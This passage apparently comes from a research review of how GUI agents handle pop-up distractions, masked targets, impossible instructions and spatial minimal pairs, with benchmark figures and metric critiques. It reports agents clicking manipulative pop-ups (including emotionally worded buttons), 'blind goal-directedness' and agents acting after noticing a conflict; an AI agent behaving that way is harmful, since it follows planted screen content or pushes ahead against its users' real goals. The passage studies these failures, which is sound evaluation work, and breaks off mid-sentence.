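The search-bar clicks are weaker evidence because a search bar is a real element, and clicking it is often the right first step in a search. SeeClick may have found the bar correctly but not accounted for the results already on the screen. Without a page on which the bar had moved, we can't tell whether SeeClick found it or clicked the bar's usual position.

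The corner clicks might even have worked, because many websites close a pop-up when the user clicks anywhere outside it, and a corner click usually falls outside. The researchers labeled both the cross and the reject buttons as correct, but a click on the background would still count as invalid. They also used text-recognition software to locate elements, and such software may miss a cross or draw too small a rectangle around it.

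Yuan and colleagues check for such clicks with a program that clicks a point in a live web page and blocks any request that would change data on the server. It records whether the click opened a new page, window or dialog, sent a request, visibly changed the page or did nothing. For 17.7% of targets on Gitea and 31.2% on Oscar, the annotated rectangle did not match the area where a click had the intended outcome. Clicks that worked outside the rectangle remained common when the researchers rewrote the instructions as tasks a user might give. On ScreenSpot-v2, they accepted 14.4% of the rejected clicks on web pages but only about 1% on phone and desktop screens.

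The Gitea and Oscar tests don't cover closing pop-ups. A dialog appears in them only as one possible result of a click, so their rates can't be used to correct SeeClick's score. If a third of its invalid pop-up clicks had worked, roughly the rate on Oscar, its gold share would rise from 6.64% to about 37%. If the simulated pop-ups closed on any outside click, the increase could be far larger. Since the researchers built the pop-ups as web pages, running SeeClick's clicks on those pages would show how many of them work.

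### Closing pop-ups out of habit

On all 662 pop-up screens, the gold action was to close the pop-up. An agent that had learned to close every pop-up, regardless of its contents or the user's goal, would score 100% and appear perfectly faithful. This could explain why SeeClick did so well on pop-ups with action lists and so poorly on search pages, where there was nothing to close.

The scoring can also penalise an agent that pursues the user's goal too directly and give full credit to one that closes a pop-up without considering the goal. With the chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o's gold share on pop-ups fell from 86.64% to 38.33%, and GPT-4V's from 67.44% to 13.36%. The researchers found that the models often ignored the pop-up and tried to use an element behind or beside it that served the goal but wasn't clickable until the pop-up was closed. Most of the resulting errors counted as invalid,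 although the models had kept to the goal and misjudged what they could click.

Researchers who tried to train faithfulness directly ran into the same problem. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model that works from text descriptions of the screen, on 3,200 non-GUI examples. Each example contained three unrelated instructions, one of them marked with a special tag. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The preferred answer responded to the tagged instruction, and the rejected answer responded to one of the others. At test time, they put the tag on the user's goal.

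The model learned to pick the tagged instruction in 96.5% of held-out examples, but it hardly improved on pop-ups. With action lists, its gold share went from 37.0% to 37.3%, and its distraction rate rose slightly, from 54.3% to 55.7%. On the chat screens, its gold share rose from 31.8% to 40.9%, or 10 more screens out of 110. Using the tag without the training lowered the gold share on chat screens to 24.5%.

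The researchers suggest that closing a pop-up has little obvious connection to the user's goal, so paying more attention to the goal doesn't help much. For example, a user who wants to add a phone to the shopping cart hasn't mentioned a pop-up. The agent needs to have learned that the pop-up blocks the page and must be closed first, which is knowledge about interfaces rather than faithfulness to the user. SeeClick may have gained this knowledge from GUI training, which would make it more useful on screens with pop-ups but not more faithful in general.

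The wording of the buttons also matters. In a smaller experiment with eight goals, the researchers rewrote the pop-up's accept button so that it seemed to fit both the distraction and the user's goal, and GPT-4o's distraction rate rose from 5.00% to 39.47%. Giving the reject button an emotional label, like "Cruelly Leave", raised the rate to 33.33%. They tested only GPT-4o and GLM-4V. Running the same test on SeeClick would be informative, because an agent that closes boxes out of habit should be less sensitive to the buttons' wording.

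A better test of faithfulness would include pop-ups that the agent should accept. The *D-GARA* benchmark (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) interrupts agents during 152 tasks in live Android apps with events such as low-battery warnings, lost connections, app crashes, permission requests and update prompts. One of its dialogs asks for access to the phone's location. If the agent refuses, the map app closes, so an agent that dismisses every dialog will fail the task.

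In most of the update prompts and similar dialogs, agents could choose "Close", and they usually did. Chen and colleagues then removed that option, leaving only a button such as "Install Now", so an agent had to go through the installation and find its way back to the task. They measured the share of tasks an agent completed despite interruptions, counting only tasks it could complete without them. Removing "Close" reduced this share from 82.35% to 9.30% for AgentCPM-GUI-8B, which is specially trained on phone screens, and from 96.15% to 41.27% for the general model Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

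Success with ordinary pop-ups therefore depended heavily on having a close button, so ordinary pop-up tests measure only the easy case for both the general model and the GUI-trained one. The agents may have learned to click close buttons without understanding the dialog. But the installation route is also longer and harder, so an agent could understand the dialog and still fail to complete the steps.

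### Later GUI-trained agents

The full D-GARA results give little evidence that GUI training makes agents more robust to interruptions. The last column shows the share of originally solvable tasks that each agent still completed when interrupted.

| Model | Kind | Success without interruptions | Success with interruptions | Solvable tasks still completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 80.3% | 68.4% | 73.8% |
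| GPT-4o | General | 69.1% | 60.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | General | 69.1% | 46.1% | 53.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-72B | GUI-trained | 50.7% | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | GUI-trained | 59.9% | 27.0% | 39.6% |

The two GUI-trained agents, UI-TARS and AgentCPM, came last. Inaccurate tapping can't be the main reason, because in these runs the agents chose an action from the screenshot and took its coordinates from Android's description of the screen. When Chen and colleagues removed that description, Gemini's success rate in interruption-free runs fell from 80.26% to 45.33%, while AgentCPM's fell from 59.87% to 56.58%. They suggest that GUI training mainly improves how a model perceives an interface, and that its planning still depends on the underlying model.

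This compares finished products, so, like the comparison of SeeClick and Qwen-VL-Chat, it can't isolate the effect of GUI training. The models differ in size and origin. UI-TARS-1.5 builds on Qwen2.5-VL, but Chen and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS against a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen. Also, D-GARA measures robustness, which is broader than faithfulness, because an agent can fail an interrupted task without doing what the interruption suggested.

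One of GPT-4o's failures in D-GARA resembles the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues describe. After an app crashed, GPT-4o reopened it, returned to the search page and pressed the search button without retyping the search term. Its record of past actions showed that it had already entered the term, but the search bar now contained something else. This is a single case. GPT-4o is a general model, so relying on past actions in this way doesn't require special GUI training.

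*Faithful Mobile GUI Agents with Guided Advantage Estimator* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an ablation. The researchers turned some steps from recorded Android tasks into traps by hiding or altering the relevant part of the screen, or by changing the goal, so that the recorded action no longer made sense. The right response to a trap was to press a system button, such as back, instead of clicking anyway. This is a different aspect of faithfulness, since the agent must detect that the screen doesn't support the action it would normally take.

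Without additional training, GUI-trained models had both the best and the worst results on the 677 test traps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B succeeded on 26.88% and OS-Atlas-Pro-7B on 3.99%, while the general models Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 14.77% and 13.88%. On unaltered steps, OS-Atlas did better than UI-TARS, with 64.36% against 26.86%. Skill on ordinary screens evidently did not predict what an agent would do when the target was missing.

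Following the user's instruction can also be wrong. Shayegani and colleagues tested nine models and found that they showed "blind goal-directedness", a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of safety, feasibility or context, in an average of 80.8% of tasks.

Hu and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-8B on ordinary GUI steps without any traps. Its success on ordinary steps rose from 60.38% to 67.09%, but its success on traps rose only from 13.88% to 16.84%, or about 20 more screens. On traps, it chose the right type of action 29.99% of the time, down from 36.63%. When the researchers added traps to the training data, success on the test traps reached 80.21%.

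This is stronger evidence about GUI training than any comparison between different models, because the base model and the scoring stayed the same. But the training was on task steps, and SeeClick's pre-training on element positions might have a different effect. The traps also have the same weakness as the pop-up screens. Every trap in the dataset has a system button as its answer, so a model could do well by learning to press one whenever a screen looks unusual.

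## Tests that hide the target or replace the instruction

If a researcher covers the button that an agent should click and the agent still clicks the same spot, it did not need to see the button and must have relied on something else, such as the rest of the screen, the wording of the instruction or a position it learned in training. Likewise, if a researcher replaces the instruction and the agent acts as before, it did not need the original instruction.

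*Agent-ScanKit* applies this logic to both screenshots and instructions. Cheng and colleagues scored 18 open GUI agents, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on five benchmarks covering phones, websites and desktop programs. They then altered one input or the other and concluded that these agents often rely more on memorisation than on reasoning. Their detailed results cover 11 agents for altered screenshots and 9 for altered instructions, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

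### What the scores measure

The main score, sensitivity, is the accuracy an agent loses when the input changes:

sensitivity = accuracy on the original input − accuracy on the changed input

The researchers used only steps that an agent had originally got right, so the first term is 100%. An agent that loses 7.3 points still gets 92.7% of those steps right.

A second score, visual memory consistency, compares the agent's new click with its own earlier click. It is the share of clicks that move by no more than 50 pixels:

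consistency = (1/N) × the number of steps where ‖new click − old click‖ ≤ 50 pixels

The two scores can disagree because the rule for a correct click is much looser than the rule for a consistent one. A click counts as correct if it falls within 14% of the recorded position, once both are scaled to a grid of 1,000 by 1,000. On a phone screen of 1,080 by 2,400 pixels, that allows an error of 151 pixels horizontally or 336 vertically. Suppose an agent first clicks exactly on the target and then, with the target hidden, clicks 140 pixels lower. The second click still counts as correct, even if it lands on the next item in a list, but it does not count as consistent with the first.

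Cheng and colleagues also report a reflection score, the share of steps where an agent responds to the changed screen by pressing back or home, waiting, or declaring the task complete.

### Masking, erasing and zooming

The researchers changed the screenshots in three ways. They masked the target with a black block, erased it by filling its area from the surrounding pixels, or enlarged the quarter of the screen containing it to full-screen size. Zooming in this way keeps the target visible but changes its coordinates and removes most of the surrounding layout.

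The table gives the success lost, in percentage points, followed by the consistency score.

| Agent | Target masked | Target erased | Zoomed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Genesis-7B | 7.3 / 94.4 | 13.7 / 83.5 | 98.8 / 86.0 |
| Aguvis-7B | 13.3 / 99.5 | 1.8 / 97.2 | 47.0 / 0.65 |
| GUI-R1-7B | 15.6 / 79.5 | 37.0 / 54.2 | 44.6 / 0.40 |
| UI-TARS-SFT-7B | 34.0 / 69.7 | 33.8 / 60.9 | 36.5 / 1.43 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 44.9 / 60.6 | 27.2 / 64.7 | 56.6 / 0.77 |
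| OS-Atlas-Pro-7B | 44.8 / 45.3 | 42.6 / 39.1 | 40.5 / 0.72 |
| AgentCPM-GUI-8B | 49.8 / 46.0 | 36.4 / 56.0 | 42.9 / 1.31 |

With the target masked, Aguvis almost always clicked where it had clicked before, and even OS-Atlas did so nearly half the time. The agents therefore often didn't need to see the part of the target that the block covered. But this is weak evidence about faithfulness, because nothing on the masked screen suggests a different goal. For example, an agent that clicks a covered "Send" button is still trying to send the message.

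The zoom test distinguishes two kinds of agent that behave similarly under masking. After zooming moved the target, OS-Genesis-7B still clicked its old coordinates 86.0% of the time and lost nearly all its accuracy. The 8-billion-parameter OS-Genesis model repeated its old clicks 95.6% of the time. Aguvis did so only 0.65% of the time and still got 53% of the steps right. Aguvis was evidently using the screenshot, so its steady clicks on masked screens can't come simply from a fixed coordinate attached to each instruction. Nine of the 11 agents repeated their old clicks less than 6% of the time after zooming.

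OS-Genesis is the model most likely to have learned a habit that ignores the screen, but there is another possible explanation. Some agents receive a text description of the screen, including each element's position, along with the screenshot. If OS-Genesis received one and the researchers changed only the screenshot, the old coordinates would still have matched the text. Cheng and colleagues used each model's official prompt, and their definition of an agent's input allows for supplementary data, so someone would need to check whether the OS-Genesis prompt included such a description. The model's uneven accuracy fits both explanations. Given one-step instructions, OS-Genesis-7B located 68.9% of targets on AndroidControl, a collection of recorded phone tasks, but only 8.4% on GUI-Odyssey, another phone benchmark.

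### Other reasons to click the same spot

The black block might itself attract clicks, since it marks where something used to be. Erasing the target leaves no block, so consistency should drop if the block was attracting the clicks. Consistency dropped for six of the 11 agents and rose for the other five, and the average barely changed, from 68.8% to 66.7%. Attraction to the block therefore can't explain the overall result, although it may matter for GUI-R1, whose consistency fell from 79.5% to 54.2%.

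An agent can also take the block as a sign that something is wrong. UI-TARS-1.5 switched to another type of action on about a quarter of the masked steps but on only 4.3% of the erased ones. Its reflection score under masking was 4.04%, so most of the switches must have been to actions that the score leaves out, such as scrolling or typing. Scrolling to look for a missing button is sensible, but none of these scores gives credit for it.

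The mask may not have hidden the target completely either. The formula in *Agent-ScanKit* blacks out the element's whole area, but the experiments used a 50-pixel block, and the erased patches were also 50 pixels. On a phone screen 1,080 pixels wide, a block that size would leave most of a wide button visible, possibly including part of its label. Some of the clicks that *Agent-ScanKit* attributes to memory may therefore be correct clicks on a button that was still partly visible.

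The rest of the screen can reveal where a fully hidden target is. If the 5 on a phone's keypad is covered, for example, a user can still find it from the 4 and the 6. Cheng and colleagues tested how much the rest of the screen contributes by taking inputs away from UI-TARS-7B-SFT. With neither a screenshot nor a one-step instruction, it got 15.1% of the steps right, whereas a random click would fall within the 14% limit at most about 6% of the time. Adding the masked screenshot raised its success to 53.8%, so most of the clicks that were still correct with the target masked depended on what the agent could see. The researchers interpret the result as reliance on "global visual memory", but an agent that works out a button's position from its neighbours would produce the same numbers.

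Testing only the steps an agent originally got right creates other problems. The test includes a habitual click only if the target happened to be in its usual place, so clicks like SeeClick's failed attempts to close pop-ups would never appear. Each agent is also tested on its own set of steps, which makes small differences between agents hard to interpret. And accuracy that starts at 100% can only fall, so any random variation in an agent's output counts as sensitivity. Running each agent twice on the unchanged screens would measure this effect.

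Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Aguvis's success rate fell 13.3 points under masking, although 99.5% of its clicks stayed within 50 pixels of clicks that had been correct. Both figures can be true only if many of the original clicks were close to the 14% limit.

Zooming is harder for the agent than masking because it has to recognise an enlarged element without its surroundings. Accuracy can therefore fall because of the unfamiliar scale or missing context, as well as memorised positions. The reflection scores suggest that the zoomed screens confused some agents. AgentCPM pressed back or home, waited or declared the task complete on 18.2% of masked steps and 13.7% of zoomed steps, even though the target was visible on the zoomed screens. OS-Atlas did so more often after zooming (12.3%) than under masking (8.55%). These agents seem to react partly to unusual screens in general.

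Zooming also can barely detect the habit SeeClick made famous, of clicking near the top right corner to close a window. When the top right quarter fills the screen, a close button at (0.95, 0.05) moves to (0.90, 0.10). An agent that always clicks (0.95, 0.05) would be off by about 7%, and the click would still count as correct. A target at (0.30, 0.40) moves to (0.60, 0.80), so the test works much better for habitual clicks near the middle of the screen.

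### A control that would separate the explanations

A better experiment would erase the target's whole rectangle and also move elements on the screen. If the target is a button in a panel with several others, the researcher could make three versions of the screen: one with the button erased, one with the button erased and the whole panel moved, and one with the button visible but swapped with its neighbour. Agents that use different rules would behave differently across these versions.

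| Agent's rule | Button erased | Button erased, panel moved | Button swapped with its neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the button, never guess | Reports it missing or looks elsewhere | Reports it missing or looks elsewhere | Clicks the button |
| Find the button, guess from the layout if it is missing | Clicks the gap | Clicks the gap in its new place | Clicks the button |
| Click the usual slot in the panel | Clicks the gap | Clicks the gap in its new place | Clicks the neighbour |
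| Repeat a fixed coordinate | Clicks the old position | Clicks the old position | Clicks the neighbour |

Erasing the button is similar to what *Agent-ScanKit* did, but it doesn't distinguish between the last three agents on that screen. Moving the panel distinguishes an agent that uses the layout from one that repeats a coordinate. The swap shows whether an agent follows a positional habit even when it can see the button. The researcher could also put a black block over an unrelated element to see whether blocks attract clicks.

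The experiment should include steps that the agent originally got wrong, and any text description of the screen must change along with the picture. The agent also needs a way to report that the target is missing.

### Replaced and missing instructions

To test how agents use text, Cheng and colleagues replaced the one-step instruction with "Click the Amazon APP" on steps where the agent had to type something or open an app. They consider a larger drop in success better, because it means the agent didn't act as if the instruction were unchanged. Success fell by 6.6 points for Aguvis, 20.1 for OS-Atlas, 41.6 for UI-TARS-1.5, 76.0 for UI-TARS-SFT and 97.7 for GUI-Owl-7B. They interpret the small drops as dependence on visual memory.

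That reading doesn't fit Aguvis well. A typing step counts as correct only if the text matches the recording exactly, and Aguvis still got about 93% of the steps right without the instruction that specified them. It could hardly have read a search term or a message off the screen before anyone had typed it. The text most likely came from the user's overall goal, which would mean the goal was still in the prompt. Aguvis could also have memorised the recordings, and the researchers suspect that agents saw tasks similar to AndroidControl's during training.

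If the goal was still there, the test gave the agent two conflicting instructions. To an agent in the middle of writing an email, a command to click the Amazon app looks a lot like a distraction, and ignoring it may be more faithful to the user. UI-TARS-SFT's large drop in score shows that it responds to the latest instruction. It doesn't show that the agent serves the user's goal better than Aguvis, or even that it carried out the new command, because the score measures only whether the original action disappeared. The Amazon app may not have been on the screen at all.

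The researchers also tried a smaller change, replacing only the first word of the instruction with empty brackets. Eight of the nine agents still chose the right type of action almost as often as before, but their success fell by between 5.2 points (Aguvis) and 57.7 points (GUI-Owl). GUI-Owl usually still chose correctly between actions such as typing and opening an app, but it often got the text or the app's name wrong.

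The most direct way to test whether an agent uses its instruction is to remove it. Cheng and colleagues gave agents either the screen alone or the instruction alone, on steps where the right action was to scroll, wait, press a system button or declare the task complete. The table shows the percentage of these steps that three of the nine agents each got right.

| Agent | Input | Scroll | Wait | Press | Complete |
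|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguvis-7B | Screen only | 49.8 | 87.5 | 99.6 | 89.2 |
| Aguvis-7B | Instruction only | 47.8 | 96.8 | 94.8 | 0.13 |
| UI-TARS-SFT-7B | Screen only | 42.2 | 68.1 | 11.9 | 49.7 |
| UI-TARS-SFT-7B | Instruction only | 37.5 | 99.2 | 85.2 | 98.5 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Screen only | 16.8 | 76.3 | 1.83 | 75.6 |
| GUI-Owl-7B | Instruction only | 17.9 | 0.00 | 2.23 | 74.3 |

An agent can score well from the instruction alone and still be doing what the user asked. For example, an agent told to go back to the previous page can press the back button without looking at the screen. Ignoring the screen becomes a problem when the instruction is wrong for the current screen, as when an agent agrees that a task is complete although an error message is showing.

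High scores with the screen alone are more troubling for faithfulness, because an agent that picks its action from the screen alone would do the same thing whatever the user wanted. Given only the screen, Aguvis chose correctly on nearly all the steps that called for a system button. It can't have been giving the same answer every time, since it also did well on waiting and completing. However, some screens make the next step obvious, such as a page that is still loading. The test also leaves out clicks and typing, where the user's goal usually matters most.

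### When the requested element does not exist

When a test hides a button, it is unclear whether the agent should still click where the button was. Several newer benchmarks avoid this problem by asking for something that isn't on the screen, so the correct response is to decline.

For *VenusBench-GD*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) made 900 such items by altering instructions that had matched a real element. For example, they changed "upper left corner" to "upper right corner" in a request for a blue circular icon. The prompt told each model to answer [-1, -1] if the task was infeasible. Of the 18 GUI-trained models, 13 got none of the items right, including Aguvis-7B and CogAgent-9B. UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 0.22%, or two items out of 900, and OS-Atlas-7B scored 5.44%. Among the general models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 18.11%, Qwen3-VL-8B 63.78% and Qwen2.5-VL-72B 78.11%.

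UI-TARS-1.5-7B scored 0.22% on refusals, compared with 18.11% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it builds on. This suggests that its developers' training made it less able to decline. On ordinary items, the two models are almost equal, at 59.09% and 57.39%. Zhou and colleagues blame overfitting for the specialists' poor scores. But a refusal counted only in the prescribed format, and a score of exactly zero for so many models suggests that some of them couldn't produce anything except an ordinary coordinate. Larger models can fail too. Holo1.5-72B had the best score on the basic items, 85.17%, and scored zero on refusals.

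A high refusal score can also mislead. GPT-4o correctly declined 43% of the impossible requests but located only 6.62% of the targets in the basic items. Researchers therefore need to report both numbers for the same model.

In *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?*, Huang, Ju and colleagues (2026) paired each impossible instruction with a feasible one on the same phone screenshot. In one kind of conflict, the instruction doesn't fit the screen, such as a request to click the red button when every button is blue. The agent should then stop and report failure. They tested ten models on 1,800 feasible instructions and 874 of these conflicts, first normally and then with a prompt asking the model to check whether the instruction was feasible.

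| Model | Feasible steps right | Conflicts handled correctly | With the feasibility prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCPM-GUI | 84.22% | 0.23% | 0.80% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.61% | 5.03% | 23.57% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.22% | 13.16% | 42.22% |
| GPT-5 | 76.22% | 1.14% | 48.40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.70% | 11.50% | 42.16% |

Here the general models were also poor at declining without the extra prompt, so GUI specialisation can't be the whole explanation. The prompt raised GPT-5's score from 1.14% to 48.40% with no loss on feasible steps, which shows that the model could often detect the conflict but rarely stopped without the prompt. AgentCPM's results hardly changed. Its training may have made acting too strong a default for a prompt to override, though the results don't rule out that it failed to detect the conflicts.

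Huang and colleagues also measured false execution, the share of conflicts in which the agent performed the type of action that the feasible instruction called for. It was 77.23% for UI-TARS-1.5 and 74.37% for GPT-5. These rates don't establish that the agents ignored their instructions, because the measure doesn't include where they clicked. An agent asked for a red button might also click the blue one because it assumes that the user made a mistake. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning and then acted anyway. Each conflicting instruction is paired with a feasible one on the same screenshot, so the researchers could also test for positional habits by measuring how often the agent clicks the same place for both.

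An agent shouldn't always decline when a target is out of view. In *IGG* (2026), a benchmark of interactive grounding, the agent first has to reveal the target. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and GUI-Owl-1.5-8B often failed because they left out the action that would have revealed it. In one task, both Qwen models scrolled eight times without success. In another, Qwen3-VL-8B and GUI-Owl kept clicking icons without first bringing up their labels. These agents had a routine for missing targets, but it didn't suit the screen. A test that accepts only a refusal would miss this problem and would penalize an agent that scrolled for a good reason.

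Ordinary grounding benchmarks give developers little reason to teach any of these responses. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) describes a grounding system with a separate refusal component, which its developers switched off for ScreenSpot-Pro because every target there exists. On such a benchmark, an agent can gain points by guessing from the usual layout but never by refusing.

The same issue arises when developers use models to label training data. The *T2T Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that turns video tutorials into training examples for agents, using a model to locate each target in a video frame. The prompt for the first pass encourages the model to give its best guess whenever there is a plausible match. A second, more cautious pass lets the model answer that the target is absent instead of inferring a position from the usual layout. Without that option, some labels would be guesses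 based on where buttons usually are, and an agent trained on them would learn to make the same guesses.

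## Tests that change one word or the look of the screen

When each screenshot comes with only one instruction, an agent can hit the target by habit, without using the instruction. A minimal pair tests for this with two items that share a screenshot but have instructions that differ in the expression that decides the target. The two targets don't overlap, so an agent that clicks the same place both times can hit at most one. Both targets stay visible, so the agent doesn't have to guess at a missing one, as it would in a test that masks the target.

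Suppose a toolbar shows the buttons Open, Save and Print, from left to right. In one item the agent must click the button to the left of Save, and in the other it must click the button to the right of Save. The correct clicks are on Open and Print, respectively. The last column of the table gives the share of pairs in which an agent gets both items right.

| Agent's rule | "Left of Save" | "Right of Save" | Items right | Pairs right |
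|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | Open | Print | 100% | 100% |
| Always click Open | Open | Open | 50% | 0% |
| Always click the button named in the instruction | Save | Save | 0% | 0% |
| Always click the top right corner of the screen | Corner | Corner | 0% | 0% |
| Choose Open or Print at random | Either | Either | 50% on average | 25% on average |

A model with certain positional habits can still pass the test. If it has learned to click on the left side of the screen whenever it reads "left", its click will move when the word changes, and it may get both items right if Save is in the middle of the screen. To detect this habit, a researcher needs pairs whose targets are both on the same side of the screen.

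### Nineteen models on 497 pairs

*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) contains 497 pairs of items (994 items in total) covering seven spatial relations, including left/right, above/below, inside/outside a panel, nearest/farthest and position in a list. Of the items, 290 use real desktop screenshots and 704 use screens generated by a program. In 253 pairs, the instructions also differ in other ways, such as the verb, so only about half are strict minimal pairs.

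The 19 models are seven commercial ones, which the researchers queried in May 2026, and 12 open ones with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest point-in-box accuracy, at 31.3%, followed by GPT-5 at 26.5%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 22.0% and OS-Atlas-Base-7B 10.1%. Human annotators scored 96.9% on a checked subset of the items, but their task was easier because they chose between two marked boxes, while the models had to produce a coordinate anywhere on the screen.

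To find out how much the models need the screenshot, Jahin and Parvez ran three controls on Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| What the model saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The correct screenshot | 22.0% |
| The correct screenshot, heavily blurred | 16.7% |
| A screenshot from another item about the same relation | 14.8% |
| A blank screen | 6.5% |

In the control with the mismatched screenshot, the researchers evidently kept the instruction and swapped the screenshot. The sections on the experiment describe it this way, although the paper's introduction calls the control "shuffled instructions".

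The blank-screen test is the most direct measure of a positional prior here. Given only the instruction, the model still hit about 65 of the 994 targets. This doesn't mean it relied on the same guesses when it had a screenshot.

Jahin and Parvez take the drop on mismatched screenshots as a sign that the model uses the screenshot. But the model still kept about two thirds of its accuracy with the wrong one. List items probably explain much of this. With the correct screenshot, the model got 81% of them right, and they made up about 115 of its 219 correct answers. The generated screens share a basic layout, with a list on the left, so the third entry on one screen may be in nearly the same place on another. A model could therefore count down the wrong list and still hit the target.

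Blurring lowered performance by 5.3 points, less than the ten-point threshold the researchers had set in advance. They suggest that the model relies more on the overall layout than on reading labels. However, blur also degrades icons and button edges, so this control can't separate reading from other visual skills.

### Left, above and the origin

Of the 19 models, 15 did better on "left of" than on "right of", including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5. The average difference across all 19 was 16.9 percentage points. A model with no preference for one side should do about equally well on both. Jahin and Parvez hypothesize that the models have learned that many controls in Western interfaces are on the left.

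The models also used the relation word. Among clicks that landed on one of the two candidates, 97.2% hit the left one when the instruction contained "left of", compared with 28.3% when it contained "right of". Overall, the left candidate received about 79% of these clicks, although it was correct only half the time. The models therefore seem to combine the instruction with a bias toward the left.

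Most of the evidence for this preference comes from generated screens. The 19 models together hit about 400 targets on the generated left/right items alone, but only about 112 on real screenshots across all the relations. The preference could therefore depend on how the program laid out the generated screens.

A preference for one side also lowers the share of pairs a model gets right. A model with accuracy p and independent answers would get both right in p² of pairs. Models usually fell below this, and Jahin and Parvez conclude that the relation word confuses them. But a difference in accuracy between the two sides would be enough to produce a shortfall. Average accuracy on left/right items was 14.8%, so a model with the average difference between sides would score about 23.3% on "left of" and 6.4% on "right of". Even if its answers were independent, it would get both right in 1.5% of pairs,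 less than the 2.2% that p² predicts.

Vertical preferences were weaker. Twelve models did better on "below" than on "above", but the average difference of 4.7 points could be due to chance. OS-Atlas was an exception and scored 28 points higher on "above". It is Qwen2-VL with GUI training, so Jahin and Parvez suspect that the preference comes from that training. Testing this would require the same comparison for Qwen2-VL without the GUI training, but that model's overall accuracy is only 3.8%, so a preference would be hard to measure.

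Llama-3.2-11B-Vision answered (0, 0), the top left corner of the screen, on 46% of items, and MiniCPM-V and the smaller PaliGemma 2 model also often gave coordinates near that point. These default clicks probably have a different cause from SeeClick's clicks in the top right corner, where close buttons often are. Jahin and Parvez interpret (0, 0) as equivalent to a "don't know" response.

### Clicks that hit neither candidate

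Models often get a minimal pair wrong for reasons other than misunderstanding the relation. The table shows where all 19 models clicked for each relation. The last column covers only clicks that hit one of the two candidates.

| Relation | Hit the target | Hit the other candidate | Hit neither | Share choosing the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left/right | 14.8% | 1.6% | 83.2% | 90.3% |
| Above/below | 16.1% | 1.7% | 79.2% | 90.4% |
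| Nearest/farthest | 6.1% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 89.1% |
| Position in a list | 31.1% | 6.8% | 60.3% | 82.0% |
| Same row/column | 4.7% | 1.7% | 92.5% | 72.8% |
| Visible/partly hidden | 6.1% | 4.9% | 88.1% | 55.4% |
| Inside/outside | 3.2% | 2.6% | 91.9% | 54.8% |

On the checked subset of 185 items, Claude Opus 4.7 clicked one of the candidates only 62 times, but 60 of those clicks (96.8%) were on the target, almost the same as the human score on the matching task. When models clicked a candidate, they generally chose the right one for most of the relations. They did no better than guessing on the last two relations, which appear only on generated screens.

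These percentages may overstate the models' ability, because the clicks that landed on a candidate probably came from easier items. Even so, they make it unlikely that the low scores come mainly from confusing left with right or above with below.

Clicks that hit neither candidate can still come from a habit. An agent that always clicks the top right corner would nearly always miss both, as would one that clicks Save when asked for the button beside it. Jahin and Parvez found that 28% of Claude Opus 4.7's failures and 21% of GPT-5's landed on or near the element named in the instruction. They don't report how many of the other misses fell where such targets usually lie. In ordinary grounding tests, *ConClick* (2026) found that 74% to 88% of wrong clicks across five datasets landed on another element rather than on the background.

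Two nearly identical clicks for the two instructions are a better sign of habit. This happened in 37% of failed pairs for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 25% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 24% for GPT-5. But Jahin and Parvez counted two clicks as identical if they were less than 10% of the screen's shorter side apart, or 108 pixels on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen. The targets in a typical list pair would be about 88 pixels apart on that screen. A model could correctly move its click toward the second row, narrowly miss the target, and still be counted as having ignored the instruction.

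Their looser measure of accuracy is too lenient. It accepts a click if its distance from the target's centre is no more than twice the target's diagonal. On generated screens, the models scored 60% to 76%, and the researchers conclude that most errors there are slight misses. But for a square target of typical size on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, the measure accepts clicks up to about 464 pixels from the centre, which could easily land on other elements. Even Llama-3.2, which often clicked at (0, 0), scored 62%. On real screenshots, where targets are much smaller, scores were only 3% to 23%, so clicks there were usually far from the target.

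### Marking the two candidates

To separate finding the candidates from choosing between them, the researchers put numbered marks on the target and the other candidate and asked four models which number was on the target.

| Model | Without marks | With marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22% | 57% |
| OS-Atlas-Base-7B | 10% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31% | 40% |

GPT-5's result is strong evidence that it understood most of the relations and had trouble locating the candidates. The gains for the two open models are much weaker evidence, because random guessing between two marks would give 50%. OS-Atlas gained 42 points but finished barely above 50%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell 32.4 points on list items, from 81% to about the level of guessing.

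Claude Opus 4.7 scored 40% on a choice between two options, which is puzzling because guessing would score about 50%. Jahin and Parvez suggest that the marks helped it little because it already located elements in a similar way without them. That doesn't explain the low score, since a model that understood the task and the relations should do much better. Claude may often have given an unusable answer, which the researchers could check in its outputs.

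The marks are useful for diagnosis but not as a fix. The researchers could mark the right two elements only because they already knew the answer. A deployed agent would have to find the candidates itself, often among dozens of elements, and finding them was the main difficulty.

Prompting Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reason about the relation before clicking raised its accuracy by only 0.5 points, which could be chance. Its outputs often named the relation correctly but then gave the wrong coordinates. This also suggests that misunderstanding the words is not its main problem.

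### Changing how a web page looks

Minimal pairs keep the screen fixed. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *GUI-Perturbed*, changed the screen and the instruction separately. They took 390 steps from Mind2Web's recordings of real websites and loaded the saved pages in a browser, where they could alter the page and recalculate the target's position. Each step has four versions:
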